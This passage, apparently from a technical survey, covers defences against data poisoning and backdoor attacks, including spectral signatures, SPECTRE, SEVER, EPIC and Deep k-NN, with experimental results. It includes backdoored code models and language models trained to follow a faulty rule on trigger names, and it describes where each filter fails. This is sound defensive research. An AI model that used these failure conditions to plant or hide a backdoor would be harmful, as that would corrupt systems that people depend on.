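These figures allow a rough check of the lemma. The variance along v is the squared singular value divided by the number of images, so clean birds have a standard deviation σ of about 17 in their widest direction. The poison moved the class average by 6.2. The figures are consistent with 500 poisoned images added to 5,000 clean ones. In that case, the average moves by one eleventh of the gap, so the gap is about 68, or 4σ. For cats and cars, the gap is about 5.6σ. The lemma requires roughly 8σ at this poisoned share, yet in the eight main experiments with 500 poisoned images, at most 7 were left after filtering. These results suggest that the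 lemma's condition, though sufficient for separation, is far from necessary.

The method did slightly worse with 250 poisoned images. The table lists the eight main experiments of that size, ordered by how often the attack worked before filtering. The last column shows how often a network trained only on clean data misclassifies the same test images as the target class.

| Target class | Attack success before | Poisoned images left (of 250) | Attack success after | Clean-trained network |
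|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bird | 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cat | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Filtering reduced attack success to about the level of a clean-trained network in every experiment. The 8.3% that remained in one of the cat experiments is nearly all ordinary confusion between classes. Clean accuracy was 92.2–92.9% before filtering and 92.2–93.0% after it, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data.

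The method removed more poison when the network had learned the backdoor better, as expected if the gap comes from training. This gives the defender some protection, since poison that is hard to find tends to work less well. But the protection is incomplete, because the filter missed almost a quarter of the poison in an attack that succeeded 74% of the time, which is still serious. The 57 poisoned images that remained were probably too few to keep the backdoor working.

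Tran and colleagues also tried a second network design, VGG, in which 250 poisoned images often failed to plant a backdoor. With 500, at most 23 remained after filtering. All these experiments used one dataset and small visible marks as triggers. Reviewers objected to the narrow evaluation and asked what an attacker who knew about the defence might do. The experiments did not test this.

### Classes that contain different kinds of things

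The lemma requires clean points to be compact, but many real classes are mixtures. Reviewers gave the example of a "mammals" class containing bears, dogs and cats. The top eigenvector might then separate bears from cats, and the filter would remove unusual clean images while leaving the poison.

Tran and colleagues tested this by merging CIFAR-10's cats and dogs into one class called "pets". They first poisoned it with cars labelled as pets. In all eight experiments, the filter removed every poisoned image, and attack success, which had ranged from 90% to 99.7%, fell to at most 0.3%. They then labelled poisoned pets as cars. The filter left at most 6 poisoned images, and attack success again fell below 0.3%.

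The covariance formula implies that two equal halves of a class with a gap g between them add 0.25g² to the variance along that gap, whereas poison with a 5% share and a gap of ‖Δ‖ adds 0.0475‖Δ‖². All else being equal, the poison must therefore lie about 2.3 times as far from the clean images as cats lie from dogs to determine the top eigenvector. This test was fairly easy, because cats and dogs look alike and training did not require the network to separate them once they shared a label. One reviewer remained unconvinced that the method would work when a clean class contains strongly separated groups.

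An experiment on spoken commands gives some support to that doubt. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned data along with 43% of the clean data, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

### Not knowing how much poison there is

If the defender assumes at most 250 poisoned images and the attacker has added 500, the filter removes 375 images and leaves at least 125 poisoned ones, even if every poisoned image scores higher than every clean one. In Hayase and colleagues' experiments, 125 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate of 63%. Doubling the assumed maximum to be safe doubles the number of images removed from every class.

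Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, consider it impractical to assume that the poison rate is known. They instead removed a fixed 10% or 15% of the data and tried 28 settings against nine attacks on models that summarize code. They judged the usual settings suboptimal against six of the attacks, although attack success differed between the usual and best settings in only five. For one attack, success was 100% with the usual settings and 4% with the best alternative. For another, it was still 99% with the best alternative. They found the best setting for each attack by retraining the model and measuring attack success, which a defender cannot measure without knowing the trigger.

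Detection also fails when too much of the class is poisoned, because the score measures distance from the average of the whole class, including the poison. Along the line between the two groups, the clean centre lies ε‖Δ‖ from that average and the poisoned centre lies (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from it. At ε = 9%, the poisoned centre is about ten times as far away as the clean one. At 50%, the distances are equal and the score cannot separate the groups, however far apart they are.

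*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) reports a failure of this kind on CIFAR-10. As poison rose from 9% to 33% and then 50% of the target class, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then 0.545. AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. At 50% poison, the backdoor worked 97% of the time. The paper does not explain the failure, but the position of the class average probably accounts for most of it.

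The drop to 0.811 is less serious than it looks because Tamang ranks images within each class and then pools the classes, so clean images that rank high in other classes lower the score. Even a perfect ranking within the target class would score only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78 at the three levels. On chest X-rays, where poison never exceeded 28% of the target class, the measured values were within 0.01 of the corresponding limits. The method therefore ranked the poison almost perfectly there, and on CIFAR-10 it broke down only at some poison share between 33% and 50%.

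### When poisoned and clean images lie close together

Everything above depends on a large gap between the means. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) treats this as a case of latent separability, and notes that defences which assume latent separability stop a broad range of attacks but fail against those designed to violate the assumption.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a class of 800 images, including 100 poisoned ones whose representations hardly differed from the clean ones. The defender knew which class to check and flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, this caught none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it caught almost half. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a similar failure against a clean-label attack. The direction of greatest variance mostly followed natural variation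 among the clean images, so the filter removed clean images at the extremes of that variation and kept the poisoned ones.

Poison may also leave a signal that is not the strongest one. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) notes that representations of source code are more varied than those of images, and that a backdoor may not concentrate along a single direction. An extension of the method therefore scores points along several top eigenvectors. In Le and colleagues' experiments with 1% poison, attack success averaged 98% when the defence used one to three directions and 11% when it used ten or more. At 5% and 10% poison, the number of directions made little difference. The number may matter more at 1% because, by the covariance formula, a small amount of poison adds little variance, so its direction is more likely to rank below several directions of natural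 variation.

Even on CIFAR-10, the method is less dependable than the original experiments suggest. With a one-pixel trigger, Hayase and colleagues found that it eliminated the backdoor with 500 poisoned images, but with 250 it lowered attack success only from 89% to 88%. With 125, attack success was 83% after filtering, compared with 63% with no defence. They attribute these failures to poison that differs from clean images in a direction where clean images vary little, so the top eigenvector points elsewhere.

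## Rescaling features with robust estimates of the clean data

Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE (Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation) for cases in which the top eigenvector follows natural variation instead of the poison. It first whitens the representations, rescaling them so that clean images have the same variance in every direction. Any direction with extra variance then probably points towards poison. To whiten the representations, the defender has to estimate how clean images vary, using a class that also contains poisoned ones.

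### An example in two dimensions

Suppose clean points have a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. Poison makes up 5% of the class and has the same spread, but its centre lies 6 units above the clean centre. This raises the vertical variance from 1 to 2.7, still far below the horizontal variance of 100. The top eigenvector is therefore horizontal, and the two groups look the same along it. Dividing every horizontal distance by 10, the clean standard deviation, reduces the horizontal variance to 1. The top eigenvector is then vertical, and the poison stands out along it.

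| | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance | Top eigenvector | Average score, clean | Average score, poisoned |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Before whitening | 100 | 2.7 | Horizontal | 100 | 100 |
| After whitening | 1 | 2.7 | Vertical | 1 | 37 |

Before whitening, the filter would catch poisoned points only by chance. It would do even worse if those points were clustered horizontally, because clean points would then get nearly all the highest scores. Something similar happened in Hayase and colleagues' experiment with 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, where the top-eigenvector filter removed almost 190 images, none of them poisoned.

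Real features are correlated, so dividing each one by its own standard deviation is not enough. Whitening replaces a representation h with Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the representations of the clean images. This subtracts the clean mean and divides by the standard deviation along each eigenvector of Σ.

Using the mean and covariance of the whole class would make the poison hard to detect. In the example, the defender would divide vertical distances by 1.65 instead of 1, both variances would become 1, and no direction would stand out. Poison further away would increase the divisor even more. At 5% poison, the squared distance between the poisoned centre and the class average cannot exceed 19 after this whitening. In 100 dimensions, clean points have squared distances of about 100, give or take 14, so it would be hard to tell poisoned points from clean ones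 by distance.

### Estimating the clean mean and covariance

With a single feature, the median and the range of the middle half of the data are easy to compute, and a few extreme values hardly affect them. The problem is much harder with many features. If clean points have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 features, they typically lie about 64 units from their centre. Each point in a tight poisoned group at the same distance looks ordinary, but if the group makes up 5% of the data, it moves the average by 3.2 units. Taking the median of each feature separately doesn't solve this, because small errors in thousands of features add up. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, explain that until about 2016 practitioners had to accept either an error that grew with the number of features or a computing time exponential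 in that number.

SPECTRE uses a method from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. Suppose first that clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction and only their mean is unknown. The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Compute the average and covariance of the remaining points.
2. If the largest eigenvalue is close to 1, stop and return the average.
3. Otherwise, project the points onto the top eigenvector. Find a distance beyond which there are more points than clean data could account for, discard those points, and start again.

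Stopping at step 2 is safe because a group of points cannot move the average far without adding variance. In one implementation that Anderson and Phillips describe, the largest acceptable eigenvalue is 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or 1.45 at ε = 5%. A tight group making up 5% of the data stays below this limit only if it lies within about 3 units of the clean centre. It can then move the average by roughly 0.15 units, compared with 3.2 without the filter.

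Step 3 requires an estimate of how many clean points should lie far from the mean, which the Gaussian (normal) distribution provides. Of 5,000 Gaussian points, about 14 lie more than three standard deviations from the mean in any given direction. If 200 do, most of them are probably poisoned. *Being Robust* also covers clean data known only to have limited variance, but with a weaker guarantee. The error in the estimated mean is then proportional to √ε instead of roughly ε. At 1% poison, ignoring constants, the error is 0.10 standard deviations instead of 0.02.

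The Gaussian assumption matters more when the covariance is also unknown. A large variance in some direction is then not by itself a sign of poisoning, since clean data might vary a lot there. But the mean and covariance of a Gaussian determine the rest of its shape, including how much the squares and products of its features vary. The filter finds the combination of squares and products that varies most beyond what the current covariance implies, and discards the points with extreme values of that combination. In the two-dimensional example, the vertical variance of the whole class is 2.7. In a Gaussian with that variance, the fourth power of the vertical distance from the mean would average 22. Here it averages 66, which shows that a small group far from the centre produces much of the variance.

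The covariance filter needs data with a mean of zero, and the mean filter needs data with a known covariance. The algorithm therefore pairs each point in one half of the data with a point in the other half, subtracts one from the other and divides by √2. This cancels the unknown mean and preserves the clean covariance, but the share of pairs containing poison may be up to twice the share of poisoned points. The algorithm estimates the covariance from these differences, uses it to whiten the original points, and then estimates their mean.

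### The guarantee and the shortage of images

SPECTRE relies on the following theorem from *Being Robust*. Let clean data follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with mean μ and covariance Σ, and let an attacker replace a fraction ε of the sample. If the sample has on the order of d²/ε² points, times a power of log(d/ε), then with a probability of at least 9/10 the estimates μ̂ and Σ̂ satisfy

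‖I − Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2)‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε))

‖μ̂ − μ‖ = O(ε √log(1/ε))

‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and O omits a constant factor. The error in the mean is in units of the clean standard deviation. If Σ̂ were exact, the matrix in the first formula would be zero. Neither bound contains d, so the error does not grow with the number of features as long as the sample is large enough.

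CIFAR-10 has far too few samples. With 4,096 features and ε = 5%, d²/ε² is about 6.7 billion, while each class has 5,000 clean images. The covariance matrix for 4,096 features has 8.4 million distinct entries. A better algorithm probably couldn't reduce the required number of samples enough. Hayase and colleagues cite a result suggesting that any efficient method needs close to d² samples, although a method with unlimited computing time would need only about d.

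SPECTRE therefore reduces the number of dimensions first. This helps a great deal, but the theorem still does not apply, because d²/ε² is 160,000 even in 20 dimensions and representations need not be Gaussian. The theorem gives a reason to expect good estimates, but the evidence that they are good enough comes from experiments.

### The algorithm

SPECTRE follows the usual sequence of training, scoring, removing and retraining, but scores examples from only one class, which Hayase and colleagues choose with a separate rule.

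1. Subtract the average of the class's representations and project them onto the k directions in which they vary most, so that k numbers describe each image.
2. Compute robust estimates μ̂ and Σ̂ of the clean mean and covariance in these k dimensions.
3. Whiten every image in the class, poisoned or not, with these estimates.
4. Give each image a quantum entropy score.

Step 1 still uses ordinary variance, which poisoned samples can influence. Hayase and colleagues considered replacing it with a robust version but saw no improvement in practice.

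### Quantum entropy scores

After whitening, there are two obvious ways to score an image. One is its squared distance from the clean centre, which counts all k directions equally and so dilutes a signal that lies in only one. The other is its squared distance along the top eigenvector alone, which misses poison that lies in any other direction.

Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, proposed a score between these two. They observed that if clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, any eigenvalue well above 1 must come from outliers, whether or not it is the largest. In SPECTRE's version, h̃ is a whitened representation, Σ̃ is the average of h̃h̃ᵀ over the class, and ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue. The score is

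τ = h̃ᵀ Q h̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) )

Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The exponential of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue with its exponential. The score is therefore a weighted average of the image's squared distances along the eigenvectors of Σ̃, where a direction with variance λ has a weight proportional to exp(α(λ − 1)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)). At α = 4, which Hayase and colleagues use throughout, the direction with the largest variance has about 55 times the weight of a direction with the ordinary variance of 1. At α = 0, all weights are equal and the score is the squared length divided by k. As α goes to infinity, all the weight moves to the direction with the largest variance.

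Suppose k = 100 and the poison consists of two groups, making up 3% and 2% of the class. Both groups lie 6 standard deviations from the clean centre, in perpendicular directions. The average scores are then as follows.

| α | Clean points | Larger poisoned group | Smaller poisoned group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 12.8 | 4.1 |
| ∞ | 1 | 37 | 1 |

Both groups stand out clearly with α = 4. With α = ∞, the smaller group doesn't stand out at all. With α = 0, both groups score higher than average, but clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, so some clean points would score just as high.

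Dong and colleagues look for a distribution of weight over directions that favours high variance but also has high entropy, meaning that the weight is spread widely. The parameter α sets the balance between these aims. The entropy is called "quantum" because the weights form a matrix, and physicists use the same measure for quantum states.

Hayase and colleagues compared the scores on three attacks, and each extreme value of α did badly on at least one. With 500 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, α = ∞ missed 118 of them, α = 0 missed 3 and α = 4 missed none. In this attack the poison itself varied in many directions, and the top eigenvector pointed about 36 degrees away from the line between the two centres. With 62 poisoned images and a three-pixel trigger, α = 0 missed 22, while α = 4 and α = ∞ each missed 5. With 250 poisoned images and a two-pixel trigger, α = 4 still missed 30,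 while the two extremes missed 69 and 97.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

If k is too small, the projection may drop the direction that separates poison from clean images, which tends to happen when the attack is weak. With a two-pixel trigger and 31 poisoned images, the method needed at least 85 dimensions. If k is too large, the robust estimates fail. In a clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images, the method worked with up to about 55 dimensions and could fail completely at 60, so no single value of k suits both attacks.

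Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures at high k to too many extreme values in the less important directions of the clean data. Sample size may also contribute. Anderson and Phillips note that a sample of n clean points in d dimensions will have a largest eigenvalue of about (1 + √(d/n))², even if the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 500 points in 500 dimensions, this is about 4. A filter that removes points whenever an eigenvalue exceeds 1.7 will then keep discarding them until hardly any remain. In their test with 10% corrupted data, the ordinary average was off by 2.5 units, and a filter using quantum entropy scores was off by 20.8. Raising the threshold to allow for the sample size reduced the filter's error to 1.0, close to what the clean points alone would give.

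For a CIFAR-10 class with 250 poisoned images added, the formula gives about 3.5 at the full 4,096 dimensions, far above the threshold of 1.45. At 100 dimensions it gives 1.3, so estimating the mean should be safe. Estimating the covariance is harder, because a covariance matrix in 100 dimensions has 5,050 distinct entries, about as many as there are images. Anderson and Phillips left robust covariance estimation from so little data to future work.

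The defender does not know which images are poisoned, so they cannot choose k by how much poison it removes. SPECTRE instead tries each k up to a maximum. For each k, it removes the suspicious images, computes the ordinary covariance of the remaining images, uses that covariance to whiten the whole class, including the removed images, and averages the quantum entropy scores. It then chooses the k with the highest average.

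This works because removing the poison from the data used for rescaling makes poisoned points look more extreme. In the two-dimensional example, if the defender has removed all the poison, the remaining data have a vertical standard deviation of 1, and the poisoned points have an average squared vertical distance of 37 from the clean centre. If all the poison is still there, the standard deviation is 1.65, and rescaling by it reduces that average to about 14.

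Across the experiments, this rule removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. Choosing the best k with knowledge of the poison would have removed 98.6% and 90.3%. A fixed k of 100 removed 86.8% on average but only 4% in the worst case, where a fixed k of 20 removed nothing.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows the attack success rate in the main experiments, where trucks were labelled as deer, both without a defence and after retraining on data filtered by each method. The triggers with several parts make poisoned images less alike, which violates the top-eigenvector filter's assumption that these images share one dominant direction.

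| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Top-eigenvector filter | SPECTRE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| One periodic pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 0.1% |
| Two periodic patterns | 250 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 0.0% |

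In an attack with a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed 249 of the 250 poisoned images. Its advantage is largest when there are few poisoned images. It also removed all the poison in every clean-label attack that succeeded more than 10% of the time. In one of these, 62 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 86%, and the top-eigenvector filter caught none of them. In the truck and deer experiments, SPECTRE missed all the poison only when there were at most 31 poisoned images, and those attacks rarely succeeded.

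In these experiments, the defender always assumed the correct number of poisoned images, which helped considerably. The exact number of images removed mattered little, though. In three attacks that Hayase and colleagues examined, once SPECTRE had removed as many images as there were poisoned ones, removing more caught few additional poisoned images.

Trucks and deer were also a favourable pair for SPECTRE. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs of classes. Against one-pixel attacks, SPECTRE never missed more than seven poisoned images. Against three-pixel attacks, attack success stayed above 20% in 4 of 18 experiments. In the worst case, the poison was 125 images of dogs labelled as cats. SPECTRE caught only one of them, and the attack succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 53% with no defence. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges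 poisoned and clean images in an earlier layer, so their representations are already mixed when SPECTRE examines them and whitening cannot separate them.

### What each step adds

To test whether the robust estimates were necessary, Hayase and colleagues ran the method without whitening, and with whitening based on the ordinary covariance of the whole class. All versions chose k automatically and used quantum entropy scores. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed.

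| Trigger | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening (SPECTRE) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| One periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two periodic patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

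A better score is not enough by itself. Without whitening, filtering with quantum entropy scores removed 131 of 250 poisoned images in the one-pixel attack, only slightly more than the 103 removed by the top-eigenvector filter. Ordinary whitening usually helped, but it still left 47 of these 250 images and 74 of 125 in the smaller attack, enough in both cases for the backdoor to partly work. Some clean-label attacks were much easier to defend against, and in one, all three versions removed all 250 poisoned images.

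A later theorem explains why robust whitening helps most with scarce poison. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, assume that clean and poisoned representations both follow Gaussian distributions and that, after whitening, the poison varies less than the clean data in every direction. Let Δ be the gap between the two centres, α the poisoned share and ξ a limit on the poison's variance after whitening. If

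‖Σ^(−1/2) Δ‖ ≥ c √(log(1/α) + ξ)

and the sample is large enough, then filtering reduces the poisoned share from α to at most a constant times α^m. The defender can have any power m, but a higher power needs a larger c.

Under Tran and colleagues' condition for the top-eigenvector filter, the required gap more than doubles when the poisoned share falls from 5% to 1%. Under the new condition, it grows by only about a quarter, if ξ is small. The new condition also compares the gap with the clean variation along the line between the two centres, whereas theirs uses the variation in whichever direction it is largest. But the theorem does not give the value of c, and it needs even more data than the estimation theorem, on the order of d²/α³ points.

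The same paper constructs a case where the assumptions hold but both weaker versions fail. Without whitening, the clean variation can be so large that the top eigenvector is almost at right angles to the poison. With ordinary whitening, all directions have equal variance, so the top eigenvector is effectively random and almost certainly misses the poison in high dimensions.

### Other networks and language models

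Anderson and Phillips tested robust estimates of the mean on representations from pretrained networks. In one experiment they mixed CIFAR-10 images of dogs into a set of cats and tried to recover the mean of the cats' 2,048 features. Filtering with quantum entropy scores came close to the true mean. Filtering along the top eigenvector did badly, both here and on representations from four language models. On the language models, the entropy filter worked well only with an added rule that stopped it after it had removed twice the expected share of bad points. Without that rule it kept removing good points, because the representations did not fit the Gaussian assumption behind its threshold. SPECTRE limits the number of images it finally removes, but its robust estimates depend on a similar threshold.

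In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) adapted SPECTRE's whitening and entropy scores to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models to answer questions correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. The detector had to use the model's activations to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. It calculated the clean mean and covariance from trusted examples, so the experiment tested whitening and entropy scores without robust estimation.

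The average AUROC was 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, where 0.5 is guessing. Whitened distance from the trusted average gave 0.82 and 0.74, although the entropy score had the advantage of also using the unlabelled test prompts. Results varied greatly by task. On addition, the combined entropy score from all layers separated the prompts perfectly in both models. Llama had learned the faulty rule for judging whether a text was positive or negative, but the many detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried on this task averaged only 0.53, and the best reached 0.74. Detection generally worked well only where the two kinds of prompt already had clearly different average activations.

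## Judging points by their gradients and nearest neighbours

The filters described so far compare each point with the shape of its whole class, but some classes have no simple shape, and a point can look odd without affecting the model. Other defences measure how each point affects training, or check whether its nearest neighbours have the same label.

### What a gradient measures

An example's gradient has one entry for each model parameter, giving the rate at which the loss on that example rises as the parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction because that reduces the loss on that example fastest.

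For the linear classifier with the hinge loss, the gradient of an example x with label y is −yx if its score in favour of y is below 1, and zero otherwise. A deer with a score of 3 has a zero gradient, and removing it would not change the trained model. A truck labelled "deer" that still scores as a truck has a gradient of the same length as x.

When training ends, the gradients of all the examples average to about zero. If poisoned examples have shifted the model's parameters, their gradients must be offsetting those of the clean examples, which would otherwise move the parameters back.

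### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, use this to protect almost any training algorithm. Their method, SEVER, repeats four steps.

1. Train a model on the remaining data in the usual way.
2. Compute every example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the top singular vector v of these centred gradients and give each example the score τ = (centred gradient · v)².
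4. If the scores are small enough overall, stop. Otherwise, remove some of the examples with the highest scores and return to step 1.

This is the spectral signature calculation with gradients in place of representations, repeated over several rounds. In the version the proof covers, step 4 draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, so an example's chance of removal is proportional to its score. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues instead removed a fixed share of examples in a fixed number of rounds.

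Poison can do harm only if its gradients are large and point in a consistent direction. As with representations, a group of such gradients cannot move the average far without adding variance. SEVER stops only when the variance is at most a constant times σ², the upper bound on the variance of clean gradients. A fraction ε of poison can then move the average gradient by at most a constant times σ√ε.

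The formal guarantee requires a set of at least (1 − ε)n good examples among the n training examples. At every setting of the parameters, the gradients of this set must have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and their average must lie within σ√ε of the true average gradient. With a probability of at least 9/10, SEVER then returns parameters from which no small step reduces the true average loss at a rate faster than

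γ + O(σ√ε)

where γ is the training algorithm's own error. If the average loss is convex, it exceeds the lowest possible value by at most O((σ√ε + γ)r), where r is the radius of the region of allowed parameters. Neither limit grows with the number of features, unlike the reach of a point that passes a sphere filter.

Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, consider these conditions too strong. The same good set has to work at every parameter setting, and the loss on each example has to be smooth, with a limit on how far its gradient can differ from the average. Normally distributed data can violate that limit because their values are unbounded. Gao and colleagues instead estimate the average gradient robustly at each step of training. With weaker assumptions and about d/ε examples, where d is the number of parameters, their error due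 to poison is of the same order. They also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better if the only assumption is that the gradients have limited variance.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on the Enron spam data, using Koh and colleagues' method to generate the poison. With 1% poison, the error never exceeded 7.4%, compared with 3% without poison. Each of the other filters they tried had an error of at least 13% under some attack. One of those filters ranked emails by the length of their centred gradients, so the direction that the poisoned gradients share seems to matter. The theory does not explain the result, because it requires on the order of d/ε training examples, which is about 500,000 here, and there were only 4,137 training emails.

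With 3% poison, six of 48 attacks raised the error further, in one case to 13.5%. Some of the poisoned emails were correctly classified after the first round of training and had zero gradients, so SEVER could not detect them. After SEVER removed other poisoned emails, the retrained model misclassified these emails, and their scores rose. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six attacks, but a defender would not know in advance how many rounds to run.

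SEVER suits attacks that aim to make the model worse overall. It is likely to fail first when clean gradients vary a lot in a few directions, which Diakonikolas and colleagues say is common in practice. The top singular vector may then follow natural variation, as it can when computed from representations. SEVER is also poorly suited to backdoors, both because a network that has learned a backdoor fits the poisoned images well, so their gradients are small, and because SEVER's guarantee covers only average loss.

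### EPIC

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studied clean-label attacks that target a single test image by making small pixel changes to about 1% of the training images.

Suppose an attacker uses altered pictures of frogs to make the model classify one particular plane as a frog. Training on these pictures has to change the parameters in roughly the same way as training on the plane with the label "frog" would, so their gradients have to be close to the gradient of that mislabelled plane. Small pixel changes can achieve this for only some pictures. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman looked for the smallest group of poisoned images that kept an attack working. When the network was trained from scratch, this group contained only 8% of 500 poisoned images. When only the last layer was trained, there were far fewer gradient entries to match, and the figure was about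 90%.

During training, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of ordinary frogs. Each poison starts from a different photograph and its gradient changes differently, so for some time that gradient resembles neither the clean frogs' gradients nor those of the other effective poisons. The remaining poisons stay closer together and do little harm. Dropping the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence removed more clean images and missed much of the effective poison.

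EPIC (Effective Poison Identification) looks for isolated gradients while the network is training.

1. Train on all the data for 10 to 30 epochs (passes through the training set).
2. In each class, choose a set of medoids. These are actual examples, picked so that the total distance from every gradient to that of its nearest medoid is as small as possible.
3. Assign each example to its nearest medoid, and drop every medoid to which no other example belongs.
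4. Train on the remaining data for a few epochs and return to step 2.

An isolated example tends to become a medoid because no other medoid represents it well, and then no other example joins its cluster. The defender sets the number of medoids, usually to 10% to 30% of the data. To save time, EPIC compares only the part of the gradient at the input to the network's last layer.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman prove a limit on the training loss L. They assume that the squared length of the gradient is always at least 2μL, so that training cannot stall while the loss is high. With a learning rate η, the loss after t steps satisfies

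L(θ_t) ≤ (1 − ημ)^t L(θ_0) + (2ρG − ρ²)/(2μ)

where ρ is the largest change in the gradient's length due to the dropped examples, and G is a limit on that length. The first term shrinks towards zero as it would with all the data, and the second is small if the dropped examples matter little. But L includes the loss on the poisoned examples, so a network that learned all the poison could satisfy the bound too. The theorem shows that the network can still learn after EPIC drops data. The evidence that EPIC stops attacks comes from experiments.

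The table shows results on CIFAR-10 against Gradient Matching, a targeted attack on networks trained from scratch. Each network trained for 200 epochs.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45% | 95.0% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% | 3 h 22 min |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.7% | 1 h 35 min |
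| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.1% | 1 h 28 min |

Using more medoids gives slightly better protection but loses much more accuracy, because many clean images are isolated too. Training time falls because the network trains on fewer images. Against Bullseye Polytope, an attack on the last layer of a pretrained network, EPIC lowered attack success from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. It was less effective against a clean-label backdoor, whose success rate on inputs with the trigger fell from 79% to 12%.

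The pretrained-network result depended on a large dataset. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman trained the last layer on the full CIFAR-10 training set, the same data used to pretrain the rest of the network. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, tested EPIC on only 50 new images per class, with poison equal to 14% of the dataset. EPIC again stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89% to 70–74% with 10% or 20% medoids, and to 33% or less with 30%. With so few images per class, many clean ones probably had no close neighbours in gradient space.

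Even on the full dataset, EPIC may discard far more data than necessary. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested it against Gradient Matching and found that it dropped about 40% of the training set but fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned images. Deleting 40% at random would have removed about 200. Attack success still fell from 75–100% to 5–10%. This fits the claim that only a few dozen poisons matter and that the rest sit in larger clusters, but Han and colleagues did not check which poisons EPIC had dropped.

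EPIC is suited to defending against targeted attacks that make small changes to varied images. It should fail first when effective poisons have similar gradients, since they would then form a cluster and stay in the training set. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman expect such poisons to be hard to make and perhaps less effective, but did not test this. Simple backdoors may produce similar gradients without any special effort by the attacker, because hundreds of images share one trigger and one false label.

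### Deep k-NN

A poisoned frog image that affects the prediction for a plane may also have a representation close to those of plane images. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this to find poison before training. For each image, their method finds the k training images with the nearest representations, and drops the image if another label is more common among these neighbours than its own. The distance-based k-NN filter that Koh and colleagues tested ignores the neighbours' labels.

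Suppose a tight group of poisoned images labelled "frog" lies among 50 clean images of planes, far from any real frogs. Each poisoned image's nearest neighbours are the other poisoned images, followed by planes.

| Poisoned images in the group | k | Neighbours labelled "frog" | Neighbours labelled "plane" | Result for each poisoned image |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Removed |
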